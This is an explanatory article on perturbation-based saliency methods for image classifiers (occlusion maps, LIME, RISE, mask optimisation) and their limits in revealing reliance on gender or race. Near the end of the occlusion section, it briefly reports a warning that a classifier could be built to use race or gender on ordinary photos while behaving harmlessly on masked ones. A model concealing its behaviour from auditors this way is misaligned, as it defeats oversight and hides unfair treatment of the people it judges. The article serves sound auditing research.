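# Perturbation-based explanations for image classifiers, and why they miss concepts such as gender and race

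## What perturbation explanations and concepts are

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a score for each label on a fixed list. A perturbation-based explanation tests what the classifier responds to by altering the picture, running the classifier again and comparing the outputs. If blurring a dog in a photograph makes the score for "dog" drop sharply, and blurring the sofa beside it changes nothing, the score depended on the dog and not on the sofa. Researchers have used this approach for more than a decade, partly because its simplest versions don't require knowing how the classifier works internally. Concerns about many classifiers involve properties of people, such as gender and race. Perturbation-based explanations may miss these properties because they usually identify regions of a picture, and a property such as gender is not a region.

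### A classifier as a function from pixels to scores

For their audit in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*, Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2020) trained a classifier that labels photographs of faces "attractive" or "not attractive". The photographs came from CelebA, a collection of 200,000 celebrity pictures with 40 annotated attributes, including Smiling, Black Hair and Attractive.

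A photograph is stored as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. The classifier is a function $f$ that maps this grid, $x$, to a list of scores, usually probabilities. The face classifier outputs a single score for "attractive", such as $f(x) = 0.8$. A score above a cut-off, say 0.5, gives the photograph the label "attractive".

Anyone who has the program can read all of $f$, but would still not know why one face scored 0.8 and another 0.3. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) studies a network that takes a crop of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. Its first layer slides 96 small filters across the crop. A person can view these filters as small coloured images because their weights multiply pixels directly. From the second layer on, the weights multiply the outputs of earlier filters.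 In between, the network sets negative values to zero and keeps only the largest value in each neighbourhood, so the contribution of any one weight depends on the image. Near the top, each unit combines 9,216 inputs.

*Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) shows that size is not the only problem. Its example is a linear classifier, $f(x) = \langle w, x\rangle + b$, which multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The weights are readable, but they are the same for every photograph, so on their own they can't explain why a particular photograph got its score. The explanation lies in the product of weight and pixel value, $w_i x_i$, which is exactly how much the score falls when pixel $i$ is set to zero. Deleting pixels one at a time therefore recovers the explanation for a linear classifier. In a deep network,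 the effects of single deletions no longer simply add up, because deleting two pixels together can do something that neither deletion does alone, but the experiment is just as easy to run.

### Perturbations, masks and saliency maps

A perturbation is a deliberate alteration of the input image, made to see how the output responds. The usual way to write one down is with a mask, a grid that gives each pixel $u$ a value $m(u)$ between 0 and 1. Pixels with value 1 stay and pixels with value 0 go. If a flat colour $\mu$ takes the place of what goes, the altered image is

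$$\Phi(x; m)(u) = m(u)\,x(u) + (1 - m(u))\,\mu .$$

A value of 0.5 mixes the original pixel and the replacement colour equally. Fong and Vedaldi also use random noise and blur as replacements.

Suppose the "attractive" classifier gives a face a score of 0.8. Covering the mouth lowers the score to 0.5, covering the hair lowers it to 0.7, and covering the wall behind the head leaves it at 0.8. Colouring each region by the size of its drop produces a saliency map, a picture that scores each pixel or region by its importance to one output. On this map the mouth would be bright and the wall dark.

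Fong and Vedaldi define an explanation as a rule that predicts how a classifier $f$ responds to certain inputs. "Rotating the picture leaves the label unchanged" is such a rule, and anyone can check it by rotating pictures and counting how often the label changes. An explanation's meaning therefore depends on which alterations were used to produce it. A map made by covering regions of an image predicts how the classifier responds when regions are covered. Most of the argument about these methods is over whether such a map also predicts how the classifier would respond if a woman in the photograph were older or had darker skin.

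### Concepts, sensitive attributes and confounding

Highlighting the mouth doesn't show why covering it lowered the score. The covering may have hidden a smile, lipstick or the absence of a moustache. Each of these is a concept, meaning a property people have a word for. In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) describe a concept as a higher-level unit than individual input features such as pixels, with examples ranging from cars and bicycles to "night time". A necklace has a fairly definite place in the image, but other concepts are spread out. Night time affects every pixel, skin tone covers all the visible skin, and age shows in the skin, the hair and the shape of the face together.

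Goyal, Feder and colleagues observe that pixels and concepts pose opposite practical problems. Changing a pixel only requires overwriting a number, but there are too many possible combinations of pixels to test them all. Few concepts are worth asking about, but changing one without altering the rest of the photograph requires a process that can generate a new image.

A sensitive attribute is a personal characteristic, such as race or gender, on which a decision should not improperly depend. An auditor will care more about whether the attractiveness classifier responds to skin tone than whether it responds to necklaces.

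Confounding makes it hard to find out whether a classifier relies on a particular property. It is a link between two properties in the data that makes one seem to cause an effect due to the other. Goyal, Feder and colleagues imagine training photographs in which the presence of cars and bicycles has a correlation of 0.8, and a classifier good enough to ignore the cars, so that editing them out hardly changes the "bicycle" score. With a method based on correlations, cars can still appear to be a reason for the bicycle label. Faces have many such links. Lipstick and long hair mostly go with women, so if women score higher on "attractive", the gap alone doesn't show whether the classifier responds to the lipstick, the hair or something else about the face.

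### One decision or many

A local explanation concerns a single decision, such as why one photograph scored 0.8. A global explanation concerns behaviour over many images, such as what tends to raise the score for "attractive". Goyal, Feder and colleagues consider global explanations more informative for deciding whether to deploy a classifier, but also more exposed to confounding. For one fixed image, the pixels determine the output, so there is no correlation to mislead the explanation, although the researchers allow that confounding may return when a method fills the covered region with content modelled on other images.

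Saliency maps are local, meaning that each one explains the classifier's output for a single image. The same pixel may fall on a lip in one photograph and a collar in another, so averaging maps over thousands of photographs produces a blur unless the faces are aligned. A concept carries over more easily from one image to another. Dash and colleagues take the classifier's output for a face with an attribute present and subtract the output for the same face with it absent. They call the difference a local importance score, and its average over all the faces is the global score. Opposite effects can cancel out in this average. If paler skin raised the output by 0.2 for half the faces and lowered it by 0.2 for the other half, the global score would be zero even though the classifier responded to skin tone in every case.

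### Two things called a counterfactual

"Counterfactual" has two meanings in this literature, and papers using one sometimes cite papers using the other.

In one usage, a counterfactual is the nearest image that the classifier labels differently. If a face scores 0.45 and is labelled "not attractive", its counterfactual is the least altered version that scores above the cut-off. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) take a photograph of a crested auklet and one of a red-faced cormorant, and look for the fewest regions of the auklet to replace with regions of the cormorant to switch the label. In their leading example, the method picks out the beak without anyone having labelled beaks beforehand.

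The other usage comes from the study of causes, particularly Judea Pearl's work. The counterfactual is the same image as it would look if one named attribute were different. Dash and colleagues write it as $P(X_{A=a} \mid A=a', X=x')$, the distribution of images that would have resulted had $A$ been $a$, given the photograph $x'$ of a person whose attribute $A$ has the value $a'$. Anything the attribute doesn't influence, such as the pose and the background, has to stay the same, while anything it does influence has to change with it, so ageing a young face should also grey the hair. Comparing photographs of different people with lighter and darker skin doesn't produce this counterfactual, because those people differ in much besides skin.

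The nearest-image search looks for an input that produces a chosen output, while the attribute question is what happens to the output after a chosen change to the input. A successful search therefore always ends in a changed label, but changing an attribute can have no effect, which is often the result people hope for in a fairness audit. Dash and colleagues think it arguable whether nearest images should be called counterfactuals when the method ignores how attributes cause one another.

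### What it can mean for a classifier to be unfair

A classifier may be wrong more often about some people than about others. The best-known demonstration is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018). In April and May 2017, it tested commercial programs that label a face male or female, using official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The error rates were as follows:

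| Classifier | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

Buolamwini and Gebru chose to sort the faces by skin type rather than race, using dermatologists' six-point scale. Racial categories differ between countries and change over time, and people within one category can have very different skin. Race is therefore hard to locate in an image, even when no classifier is involved.

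The figures are now dated. According to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, IBM no longer produces facial analysis software and Microsoft announced that it would retire gender classification. Elobaid (2026), in *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models*, tested four general-purpose models that accept images. On one of the two test sets, the models identified women's gender correctly 93 to 99 percent of the time and men's 98 to 99 percent. One model was less accurate on age, coming within five years for 67 percent of people in their thirties and 8 percent of those over seventy.

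Unequal error rates between groups don't establish that a classifier's output depends on the attribute that defines the groups. Buolamwini and Gebru warn that darker skin may be correlated with facial geometries or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data. Muthukumar later found that skin type had a minimal effect on the classification, according to *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020). In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) found that three face-matching models were less accurate for people who use she/her pronouns, and traced the gap to the greater variety of hairstyles in that group.

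The other kind of unfairness is an output that changes when the sensitive attribute changes but everything unrelated to it stays the same. Dash and colleagues call a classifier biased with respect to an attribute if editing that attribute flips the predicted label, and flips it more often in one direction than in the other. This notion is more useful for "attractive" than an error rate, because errors can only be measured against the labels in the dataset. If the people who supplied those labels preferred pale skin, a classifier with no errors would reproduce their preference.

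*Ask Me Again Differently* (2025) tested vision-language models with yes-or-no questions about people's personalities. For more than 80 percent of the negative traits, the models gave darker-skinned people a higher than average probability of "yes". The test compared groups of photographs, so confounding could explain some of the difference.

### The claim about perturbation methods

In a survey of earlier work, Dash and colleagues write that methods that cover image regions, or that change the smallest parts needed to alter the output, are "not designed to capture high-level concepts" and do not let anyone study a classifier's fairness with respect to concepts people understand, "e.g. gender or race". They cite Zeiler and Fergus, who moved a grey square across photographs and recorded the scores, as an example of covering. For the smallest changes, they cite Fong and Vedaldi; Goyal, Wu and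 colleagues; and *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions* by Luss, Chen and colleagues (2020).

That sentence makes a claim about purpose and a claim about capability, and the second does not follow from the first. The claim about purpose also fits some of the cited works better than others. Goyal, Wu and colleagues mention fairness as one of their motives, with the example of a surveillance system that selects a traveller for extra screening. Luss and colleagues train separate classifiers for concepts such as lipstick and hair colour, which seem "high-level", and then look for the fewest concepts they could add to a face to change its label.

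Elsewhere in the paper, Dash and colleagues make the narrower claim that occluding pixels does not support counterfactual reasoning about high-level concepts. This is close to true by definition if "counterfactual" is meant in the causal sense, because a grey square over a cheek doesn't produce the same person with different skin. The broader claim must also rule out indirect evidence, and the support for it is suggestive but not decisive. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) mentions an earlier study that masked parts of the face to find the source of unequal errors. Its results pointed to the nose but did little to separate the aspects of identity involved. One such result doesn't show that masking must always fail in this way. Dash and colleagues don't test the broader claim either. Their bias measurements compare edited faces with mirrored and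 brightened photographs, not with occlusion maps, and they left gender unedited because social perceptions of it are too inconsistent to support a causal graph.

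## Occlusion maps, made by covering parts of an image

A network that labels a photograph "Pomeranian" may be responding to the dog, or to the things that usually surround dogs in photographs. Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know which, and their way of finding out is about as simple as a perturbation can be:

1. Run the classifier on the untouched photograph and note the score for the label.
2. Put a grey square over the top left corner, run the classifier again and note the new score.
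3. Move the square along by a few pixels and repeat, row by row, until it has crossed the whole photograph.
4. Colour each position according to the score noted there.

The resulting picture is an occlusion map. Zeiler and Fergus plotted the score itself, so important places appear as dips. The alternative is to plot the drop,

$$S(i,j) = f(x) - f(x_{(i,j)}),$$

where $f$ is the score for the label, $x$ is the photograph, and $x_{(i,j)}$ is the same photograph with the square centred on row $i$ and column $j$.

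Suppose the original photograph scores 0.90 for "Pomeranian". Covering the dog's face with the square lowers the score to 0.20, a drop of 0.70. Covering the grass lowers it to 0.89, a drop of 0.01. Covering a ball beside the dog raises it to 0.93, so the drop is −0.03, which means the ball had been counting slightly against the label.

One of Zeiler and Fergus's three test photographs shows a Pomeranian with a tennis ball. Covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "Pomeranian". They also recorded the most probable label for each position of the covering square. The label was "Pomeranian" for most positions, but "tennis ball" when the square hid the face and left the ball visible.

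Zeiler and Fergus also found the feature map (the grid of responses from one internal filter) that responded most strongly to each photograph. In one of the other two photographs, a picture of a car, that feature map responded to text on the bodywork, but the score depended most on the wheel. In the other, which contained several objects, it responded to faces, while the score depended on a dog. A network can therefore respond strongly to something that has little influence on a particular label. Three photographs can't show how often this happens, but they do show that finding a "face detector" inside a classifier isn't enough to establish what its output depends on.

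### Patch size, stride and cost

The person making the map has to choose the side of the square, $k$, and the stride, $s$, which is how far the square moves between runs. If the square stays inside a picture of side $H$, the number of runs is

$$\left(\left\lfloor \frac{H-k}{s} \right\rfloor + 1\right)^2 .$$

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, used a 64-pixel square with a stride of 8 as a baseline for their own method. On a picture 224 pixels wide, that takes 441 runs, while a stride of 1 would take 25,921. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Multimodal Chemistry Olympiad Exams* (2025) describes a 56-pixel black square with a stride of 28, which would need only 49 runs on a picture of that size. A shorter stride gives a finer map, but halving it roughly quadruples the number of runs.

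Patch size affects how to interpret the map more than how much computation it takes. A large square may cover the dog's face and the ball together, so the drop in the classifier's score reflects the loss of both. A small square may hide too little to affect the score, since, as Petsiuk and colleagues point out, a good classifier can often use the surroundings to make up for a small missing detail.

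A worse problem, which no choice of square fully solves, is that occlusion maps can miss parts of an image that matter mainly in combination. For example, a face might score 0.90 with both eyes visible, 0.88 with either eye covered and 0.30 with both covered. A square big enough for only one eye lowers the score by just 0.02 at each, so both eyes look about as unimportant as the background, even though covering them together lowers it by 0.60. Evidence of a person's gender or age is spread out in much the same way, so the classifier may depend heavily on a group of patches even when covering any one of them barely changes the score.

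### LIME and RISE

The obvious remedy is to hide several regions at once, in many combinations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method called LIME that does this with super-pixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. A list $z'$ of ones and zeros records which super-pixels are visible and which are grey, and $z$ is the corresponding picture. LIME runs the classifier on many such pictures and fits a linear model to the scores by minimising

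$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - w \cdot z'\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

The weight $w_i$ is the importance of super-pixel $i$. The factor $\pi_x(z)$ makes pictures closer to the original count more. $D$ measures the distance from the original, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly a picture's influence fades with that distance. LIME also limits the number of super-pixels with non-zero weights so that a person can understand the result.

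Ribeiro and colleagues examined why Google's Inception network gave a picture of an acoustic guitar a higher score for "electric guitar" (0.32) than for "acoustic guitar" (0.24). They limited the explanation to 10 super-pixels. The super-pixels that led to the mistake included the fretboard. Explaining one Inception prediction took around ten minutes at the time.

RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, dispenses with both the super-pixels and the linear model. It starts from a grid of 7 by 7 cells and keeps or removes each cell with equal probability. It then enlarges the grid smoothly to slightly more than the size of the picture and crops it at a random offset. The smoothing avoids sharp edges, and the random offset keeps the cells from always falling in the same places. After $N$ such masks $M_1, \dots, M_N$, the importance of pixel $\lambda$ is

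$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M]\,N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x \odot M_i)\, M_i(\lambda),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the picture and the mask pixel by pixel. In words, this is the average score over the runs in which the pixel was visible. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another, and the maps still came out noisy in some cases, particularly when objects differed in size.

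The three methods give quite different numbers for the two eyes and a wall that never matters. The numbers in the LIME row come from a linear model with a constant term, fitted with equal weights for all combinations.

| Method | Hidden in each run | Summary of the scores | One eye | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion map | One region | Drop when the region is hidden | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| LIME | Several regions | Weight in the linear model | 0.30 | 0.00 |
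| RISE | About half the picture | Mean score when the region is visible | 0.89 | 0.74 |

LIME and RISE both identify the eyes as important. RISE values are averages, so only the differences between regions are informative, and the wall's value of 0.74 does not by itself show that the wall matters. LIME's linear model predicts a score of 1.04 when both eyes are visible, which is impossible for a probability. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that a strongly non-linear classifier may have no faithful linear explanation, even for close variations of a single image.

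### Three choices in every removal method

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that 26 explanation methods, including these three, are each defined by three choices: how to remove features, which output to study and how to summarise the results. The features can be pixels, patches or super-pixels.

Covert and colleagues describe the removal step using $F(x_S)$, the classifier's output when only the features in a set $S$ are available. Ideally, $F$ shouldn't depend on the missing features. Blurring falls short of this because a blurred mountain is still recognizable.

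The map depends on which output is measured. The chemistry-exam method measures drops in the logarithm of the probability. On that scale, a fall from 0.90 to 0.45 is as large as a fall from 0.02 to 0.01, whereas in plain probability the first is 45 times as large. The output can also come from inside the network. When Zeiler and Fergus covered the left eye in five dog photographs, an intermediate layer changed more consistently across the dogs than when they covered random parts.

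The summary is necessary because there are so many combinations. RISE's grid of 49 cells allows $2^{49}$ masks, or about 560 trillion, before any shifting. An occlusion map needs only one run per region, but it misses regions that can substitute for one another. The most common summary among the 26 methods is the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages what a feature adds over all the orders in which the features could be revealed. It gives each eye 0.30, which adds up to the 0.60 that the eyes contribute together.

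### What to put in the gap

Removing part of the image causes the most trouble. A photograph with a grey square in the middle is unlike almost anything in the training data, and the classifier's output reflects both the loss of what was there and the presence of the square. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval piece of a picture shown on a plain background, which a classifier may confidently label "balloon".

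What surrounds the visible pixels can change the score a lot. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) reports a picture in which the same visible pixels scored 0.34 for "spaniel" when surrounded by grey and 0.93 when surrounded by a blurred version of the original. Some of the 0.93 comes from the broad shapes and colours that survive blurring, and the 0.34 may partly reflect the grey, so neither can be taken as the true score for the visible pixels.

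Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured the problem on 10,000 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They blacked out patches of 16 by 16 pixels and ran ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network (one that slides filters across the picture). With a quarter of the picture black, most of the new answers had little to do with the original photograph. With half the patches black, the network's answers shifted towards a few unrelated labels such as "maze", "carton" and "crossword puzzle", the last of which does resemble a picture full of black squares.

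This bias affects the explanations. Jain and colleagues produced LIME explanations for ResNet-50 with eight fill colours and compared the most important regions for all 28 pairs of colours. The explanations agreed barely more than random ones would have.

A single square 64 pixels wide hides about 8 percent of a 224-by-224-pixel picture, so a classic occlusion map probably suffers less than LIME or RISE from using pictures unlike the training data. Still, Jain and colleagues show a flatworm photograph in which even a small mask changes the label. LIME and RISE hide many regions at once, which lets them detect features that can replace each other but also takes the picture furthest from anything the network was trained on.

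One response is to fill the gap with something plausible. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, used a generative model to paint the missing region $r$ to match the rest of the picture, $x_{\setminus r}$. The quantity they wanted is the average score over all plausible fillings:

$$p(c \mid x_{\setminus r}) = \mathbb{E}_{x_r \sim p(x_r \mid x_{\setminus r})}\bigl[\,p(c \mid x_{\setminus r}, x_r)\,\bigr].$$

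Covert and colleagues argue that this kind of averaging is the only way to remove features that is consistent with the rules of probability. Chang and colleagues compared six fillings on 1,971 images, using masks optimised by a search, and measured how much of each saliency map fell outside a box drawn around the object. The maps made with their strongest generative model had the least outside the box. This result is encouraging but not conclusive, because a classifier might be using the background, and a map that correctly showed this would score badly.

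Generated infill can also hide a classifier's reliance on features that indicate gender. If the covered region is a woman's mouth, the generator bases the infill on her eyes, hair and jaw, and will most likely paint another woman's mouth. The score then barely changes, even if the classifier relies on the mouth to tell women from men. The method measures how much a region adds to what the rest of the image already shows, and for a property visible across the whole face, that may be close to nothing for every region.

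### Removing a region without filling it

Another solution is to use a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and turns each one into a token, a list of numbers tagged with the patch's position. It can run on an incomplete set of tokens, so Jain and colleagues dropped the tokens for the regions they wanted to remove. Their transformer, ViT-S, mostly kept its original label even with large parts of the picture missing, and when the label changed, the new one was usually related to the old. LIME explanations also became informative. Removing the regions they ranked highest changed ViT-S's labels faster than removing regions chosen at random or taken from another network's explanation. Training ResNet-50 on pictures with half the patches blacked out brought a similar improvement, but the explanation then describes the retrained network rather than the one somebody wanted to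 audit.

*Activation-Deactivation* (Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler, 2025) proposes switching off the parts of a convolutional network that correspond to the hidden region. Its algorithm, ConvAD, sends the mask through the network alongside the picture. At each convolution, it calculates the share of each internal value's inputs that came from visible positions, and sets the value to zero if that share doesn't exceed a threshold. When nothing is hidden, the network behaves exactly as it would without ConvAD.

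Chanchal and colleagues tested ConvAD on three networks by looking for small sets of pixels that were enough to keep a label. In one photograph of an ibex, each of four ordinary fill values led to a set that kept the label "ibex" without containing any part of the animal, while ConvAD's set included some of it. They then pasted such sets onto 100 plain backgrounds, and in most cases ConvAD's sets kept their label more often than the others. No single fill value, including grey, was best across the networks and datasets.

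ConvAD needs access to the network's internals and currently works only for convolutional networks. Information also leaks where a filter straddles the edge of the hidden region. A zero inside the network is still a replacement value, so ConvAD seems to move the choice of replacement to a better place, inside the network, without eliminating it.

### Vision transformers and vision-language models

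Transformers avoid missingness bias only if the tokens for the covered patches are removed, not just blacked out. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) put black patches on brain scans and ran a vision transformer trained to find tumours. Its predictions shifted towards "healthy" although the tumours were still visible, even when the patches avoided the centre of the scan.

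Their remedy leaves the network unchanged and corrects its raw outputs $z$ with a linear formula, $Wz + b$, fitted so that masked scans receive the label the network gave the unmasked ones. With two labels, the formula has only six adjustable numbers, yet it still made LIME's rankings more accurate. Oddly, the target label remains "tumour" even when the patches cover the tumour. But with so few numbers to adjust, the formula can do little more than cancel a general drift towards one label.

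In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) ran 13 explanation methods, including occlusion, RISE and LIME, on eight networks. They found that the methods' rankings on convolutional networks did not reliably predict their rankings on transformers. Covering methods have the advantage of running on any network, whereas Attention Rollout, which reads a transformer's internal weights, worked on only one of the seven transformer-type networks in the comparison.

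Researchers now also cover parts of pictures to study vision-language models, which take an image and a question and write an answer. Each run takes more computation than with an image classifier, so *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) limits the number of runs by blurring image tokens in at most 20 groups. The covered regions are now often whole objects, and *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (2025) compares ways of hiding them. A mask that follows an object's outline exactly can leave a silhouette that the model still recognises, while a rectangle may also hide neighbouring objects.

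*Don't Just Look, Intervene* (2026) rejects blur because it can preserve a region's meaning, and flat colour because it can add a new meaning. Instead, it uses an image generator to replace the region, with instructions from another model about what should appear for the correct answer to become false. The score therefore measures the effect of replacing the region with something specific, rather than the effect of removing it.

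*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) describes a pipeline that takes the main noun from a question such as "Is there a spoon in the image?", uses a detector to find the spoon, and blurs it. When the detector finds nothing, the pipeline blurs the whole picture. That happened for under 3 percent of the questions on two test sets but about 19 percent on a third, mostly because of charts. The approach depends on the question being about something that can be located in the picture.

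### What a drop in the score establishes

A large drop on an occlusion map is good evidence only that covering that region of that photograph with the chosen replacement lowered the score. A small drop is weaker evidence that the classifier did not use the region, because another region may have supplied the same information.

Some properties are not confined to a region that can be covered. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". The presence or absence of super-pixels cannot explain this label, because greying out any one of them leaves the rest of the picture sepia. Skin tone poses much the same problem, and covering the whole face to hide it would also hide the eyes and the smile.

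An unremarkable map therefore doesn't show that a classifier ignores race or gender. Sridhar and colleagues warn that someone could also exploit the strangeness of masked pictures to build a classifier that conceals its use of these attributes. Such a classifier could rely on race or gender in ordinary photographs and on something harmless whenever a picture looks masked.

Even when a map is clear and accurate, the reader has to infer which property of the marked region influenced the classifier. Petsiuk and colleagues show a photograph of several sheep in which ResNet50 also detected a cow, and their map for "cow" marks the one black sheep. They suggest that the training data contained few black sheep, which is plausible, but testing whether the colour was responsible would require a picture of the same sheep in white.

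## The smallest region that keeps or destroys a prediction

An occlusion map requires choosing the shape and size of the covered region in advance. A search can instead try regions of any shape and return the smallest one that keeps or destroys the prediction. This also finds features that matter only in combination, such as the two eyes, either of which can substitute for the other.

### Keeping a label and destroying it

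*Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) defines two regions of an image. The smallest sufficient region is the smallest part that alone allows a confident classification. The smallest destroying region is the smallest part whose removal prevents a confident classification.

These sound like two names for the same region, but a photograph of two dogs shows that they aren't. Suppose a classifier gives it the following scores for "dog":

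| Visible | Score for "dog" |
|---|---|
| Both dogs | 0.95 |
| Left dog only | 0.90 |
| Right dog only | 0.90 |
| Neither dog | 0.05 |

In an image with two dogs, either dog is enough to keep the label, so the smallest sufficient region is one dog, or perhaps only its face. Removing one dog leaves the other, so the smallest destroying region must include parts of both. The destroying region is the smaller one when a label depends on two things at once. If "tennis player" scores highly only when a person and a racket are both visible, the sufficient region must contain both, but removing the racket is enough to destroy the label.

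Dabkowski and Gal show a real case of the first kind, a photograph of several seals. The sufficient region is a small piece of one seal's face with whiskers. Even a person would struggle to recognise it, yet the classifier is over 90 percent confident. The destroying region is much larger. In *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019) generally found the opposite, that destroying a prediction takes fewer pixels than keeping it. Both findings can be true, because a photograph of a single object probably contains less redundant evidence than one of a group of seals.

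### Searching for a mask

Fong and Vedaldi turned each definition into a quantity that a computer can minimise. In their deletion game, the search looks for the mask

$$m^* = \arg\min_{m}\; \lambda\,\lVert 1-m\rVert_1 + f_c(\Phi(x;m)).$$

Here $f_c$ is the score for the label $c$, and $\Phi(x;m)$ is the picture with the masked-out parts replaced, usually by blur. The term $\lVert 1-m\rVert_1$ adds up how much of the picture the mask removes, and $\lambda$ sets the price of removing it. The preservation game charges for what stays visible and rewards a high score:

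$$m^* = \arg\min_{m}\; \lambda\,\lVert m\rVert_1 - f_c(\Phi(x;m)).$$

The price $\lambda$ matters a great deal. Suppose a photograph scores 0.90 for "dog", and measure area as a share of the picture. The deletion game then compares these totals:

| Removed | Area | Score left | Total if $\lambda = 1$ | Total if $\lambda = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| The dog's face | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
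| The whole dog | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.05 |

The method selects the dog's face when the penalty on the region's size is higher and the whole dog when it is lower, even though the classifier is the same.

Trying every mask is impossible, so Fong and Vedaldi let mask values lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and ran 300 steps of gradient descent per picture. At each step, the computer calculates how a slight change to each mask value would affect the total, then adjusts all the values together. This procedure needs the classifier's gradients as well as its outputs, while an occlusion map needs only the outputs.

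### Masks that exploit the network's quirks

A full-resolution mask for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 adjustable values, so a search can find ways to lower the score without hiding the object. One of Fong and Vedaldi's early masks added swirls along the rim of a cup. Another was meant to delete a pole, but left it in place and added sharp artificial marks to the sky. Dabkowski and Gal show a mask so faint that the altered photograph of a tabby cat looks untouched, although the classifier no longer recognises the cat. Such masks resemble adversarial examples, which are pictures with tiny alterations designed to fool a network. They expose a weakness in the network, but don't show what it relies on in ordinary photographs.

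Fong and Vedaldi's full objective makes these tricks harder:

$$\min_{m}\; \lambda_1\lVert 1-m\rVert_1 + \lambda_2\sum_{u}\lVert\nabla m(u)\rVert_\beta^\beta + \mathbb{E}_\tau\bigl[f_c(\Phi(x(\cdot-\tau);m))\bigr].$$

The first term penalizes size, as before, and the second penalizes roughness. $\nabla m(u)$ is the change in the mask between pixel $u$ and its neighbours. Raising it to the power $\beta$, which they set to 3, penalizes one abrupt jump more than several gradual steps. The third term is the score averaged over small random shifts $\tau$ of the picture, called jitter, so a pattern that works only when it lines up exactly with particular pixels loses its effect. The search also adjusts a coarse grid of 28 by 28 values, which the program enlarges and blurs, so the mask can't contain fine patterns.

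To check that the masks covered the right places, Fong and Vedaldi reduced them to simple shapes and applied them to 5,000 photographs, using blur, noise and a constant colour. The classifier's scores fell quickly with all three. A mask that depended on a delicate pattern would probably have failed this test.

A smooth mask, however, can't pick out details such as the tiny haemorrhages that decide some medical diagnoses. Wagner and colleagues let every pixel vary separately and instead constrain the network's internal units, so that each unit can respond to the masked picture only as far as it responded to the original. Without this rule, their search could get the network to label a photograph of an agama, a kind of lizard, as "limousine" by revealing only parts of it, but with the rule it couldn't.

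Dabkowski and Gal look for a single mask that keeps the label when only the masked region is visible and destroys it when that region is removed. In the two-dog picture, such a mask has to include both dogs. They also trained a second network to produce the mask in one step, at more than a hundred pictures per second. At first this network ignored the label they gave it and always masked the most prominent object. They corrected this by supplying a false label 30 percent of the time and penalising any non-empty mask in those cases. However, the network only predicts a good mask, with no guarantee that a smaller one doesn't exist.

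### A spoon, and eyes against feet

One photograph in Fong and Vedaldi's paper shows a jar of chocolate sauce and a spoon. The mask for "chocolate sauce" marked the spoon. They then covered each object by hand with a plain box, which can't exploit artefacts in the classifier as an optimised mask can. Covering the spoon lowered the score more than covering the jar. They explain this by saying that ImageNet photographs labelled "chocolate sauce" contain more spoons than jars. That is plausible, but they checked it only by looking through some of the images.

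They also used the masks to test whether animals' faces generally matter more than their feet, as had seemed to be the case. They used 3,558 photographs from 76 animal classes in which annotators had marked the positions of eyes and feet, and averaged the mask over a 5-by-5-pixel window around each marked point. Lower values meant that the mask had removed more there. In all 76 classes, the average was lower at the eyes. The value at the feet was 3.82 times the value at the eyes for tigers, but only 1.07 times for bison.

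Agreement across 76 classes is good evidence about where the masks fall, but weaker evidence about eyes in particular, since a mask this smooth can hardly remove an eye without removing some of the face around it. The test also required annotators to mark where the feature is, which they can do for an eye but not for "old" or "female", because neither has a specific location on a face.

### Fixing the area

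Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, object to the earlier objective because it adds together a score, an area and a roughness, which have no common unit. Different prices give different masks, and nothing says which is right. Their solution is to fix the area as a share $a$ of the picture's $|\Omega|$ pixels, allow only masks from a set $\mathcal{M}$ that are smooth enough, and maximise the score alone:

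$$m_a = \arg\max_{m\in\mathcal{M},\;\lVert m\rVert_1 = a|\Omega|} f(\Phi(x;m)).$$

They repeat this for several areas and keep the smallest one at which the score reaches a chosen level $f_0$:

$$a^* = \min\{a : f(\Phi(x;m_a)) \ge f_0\}.$$

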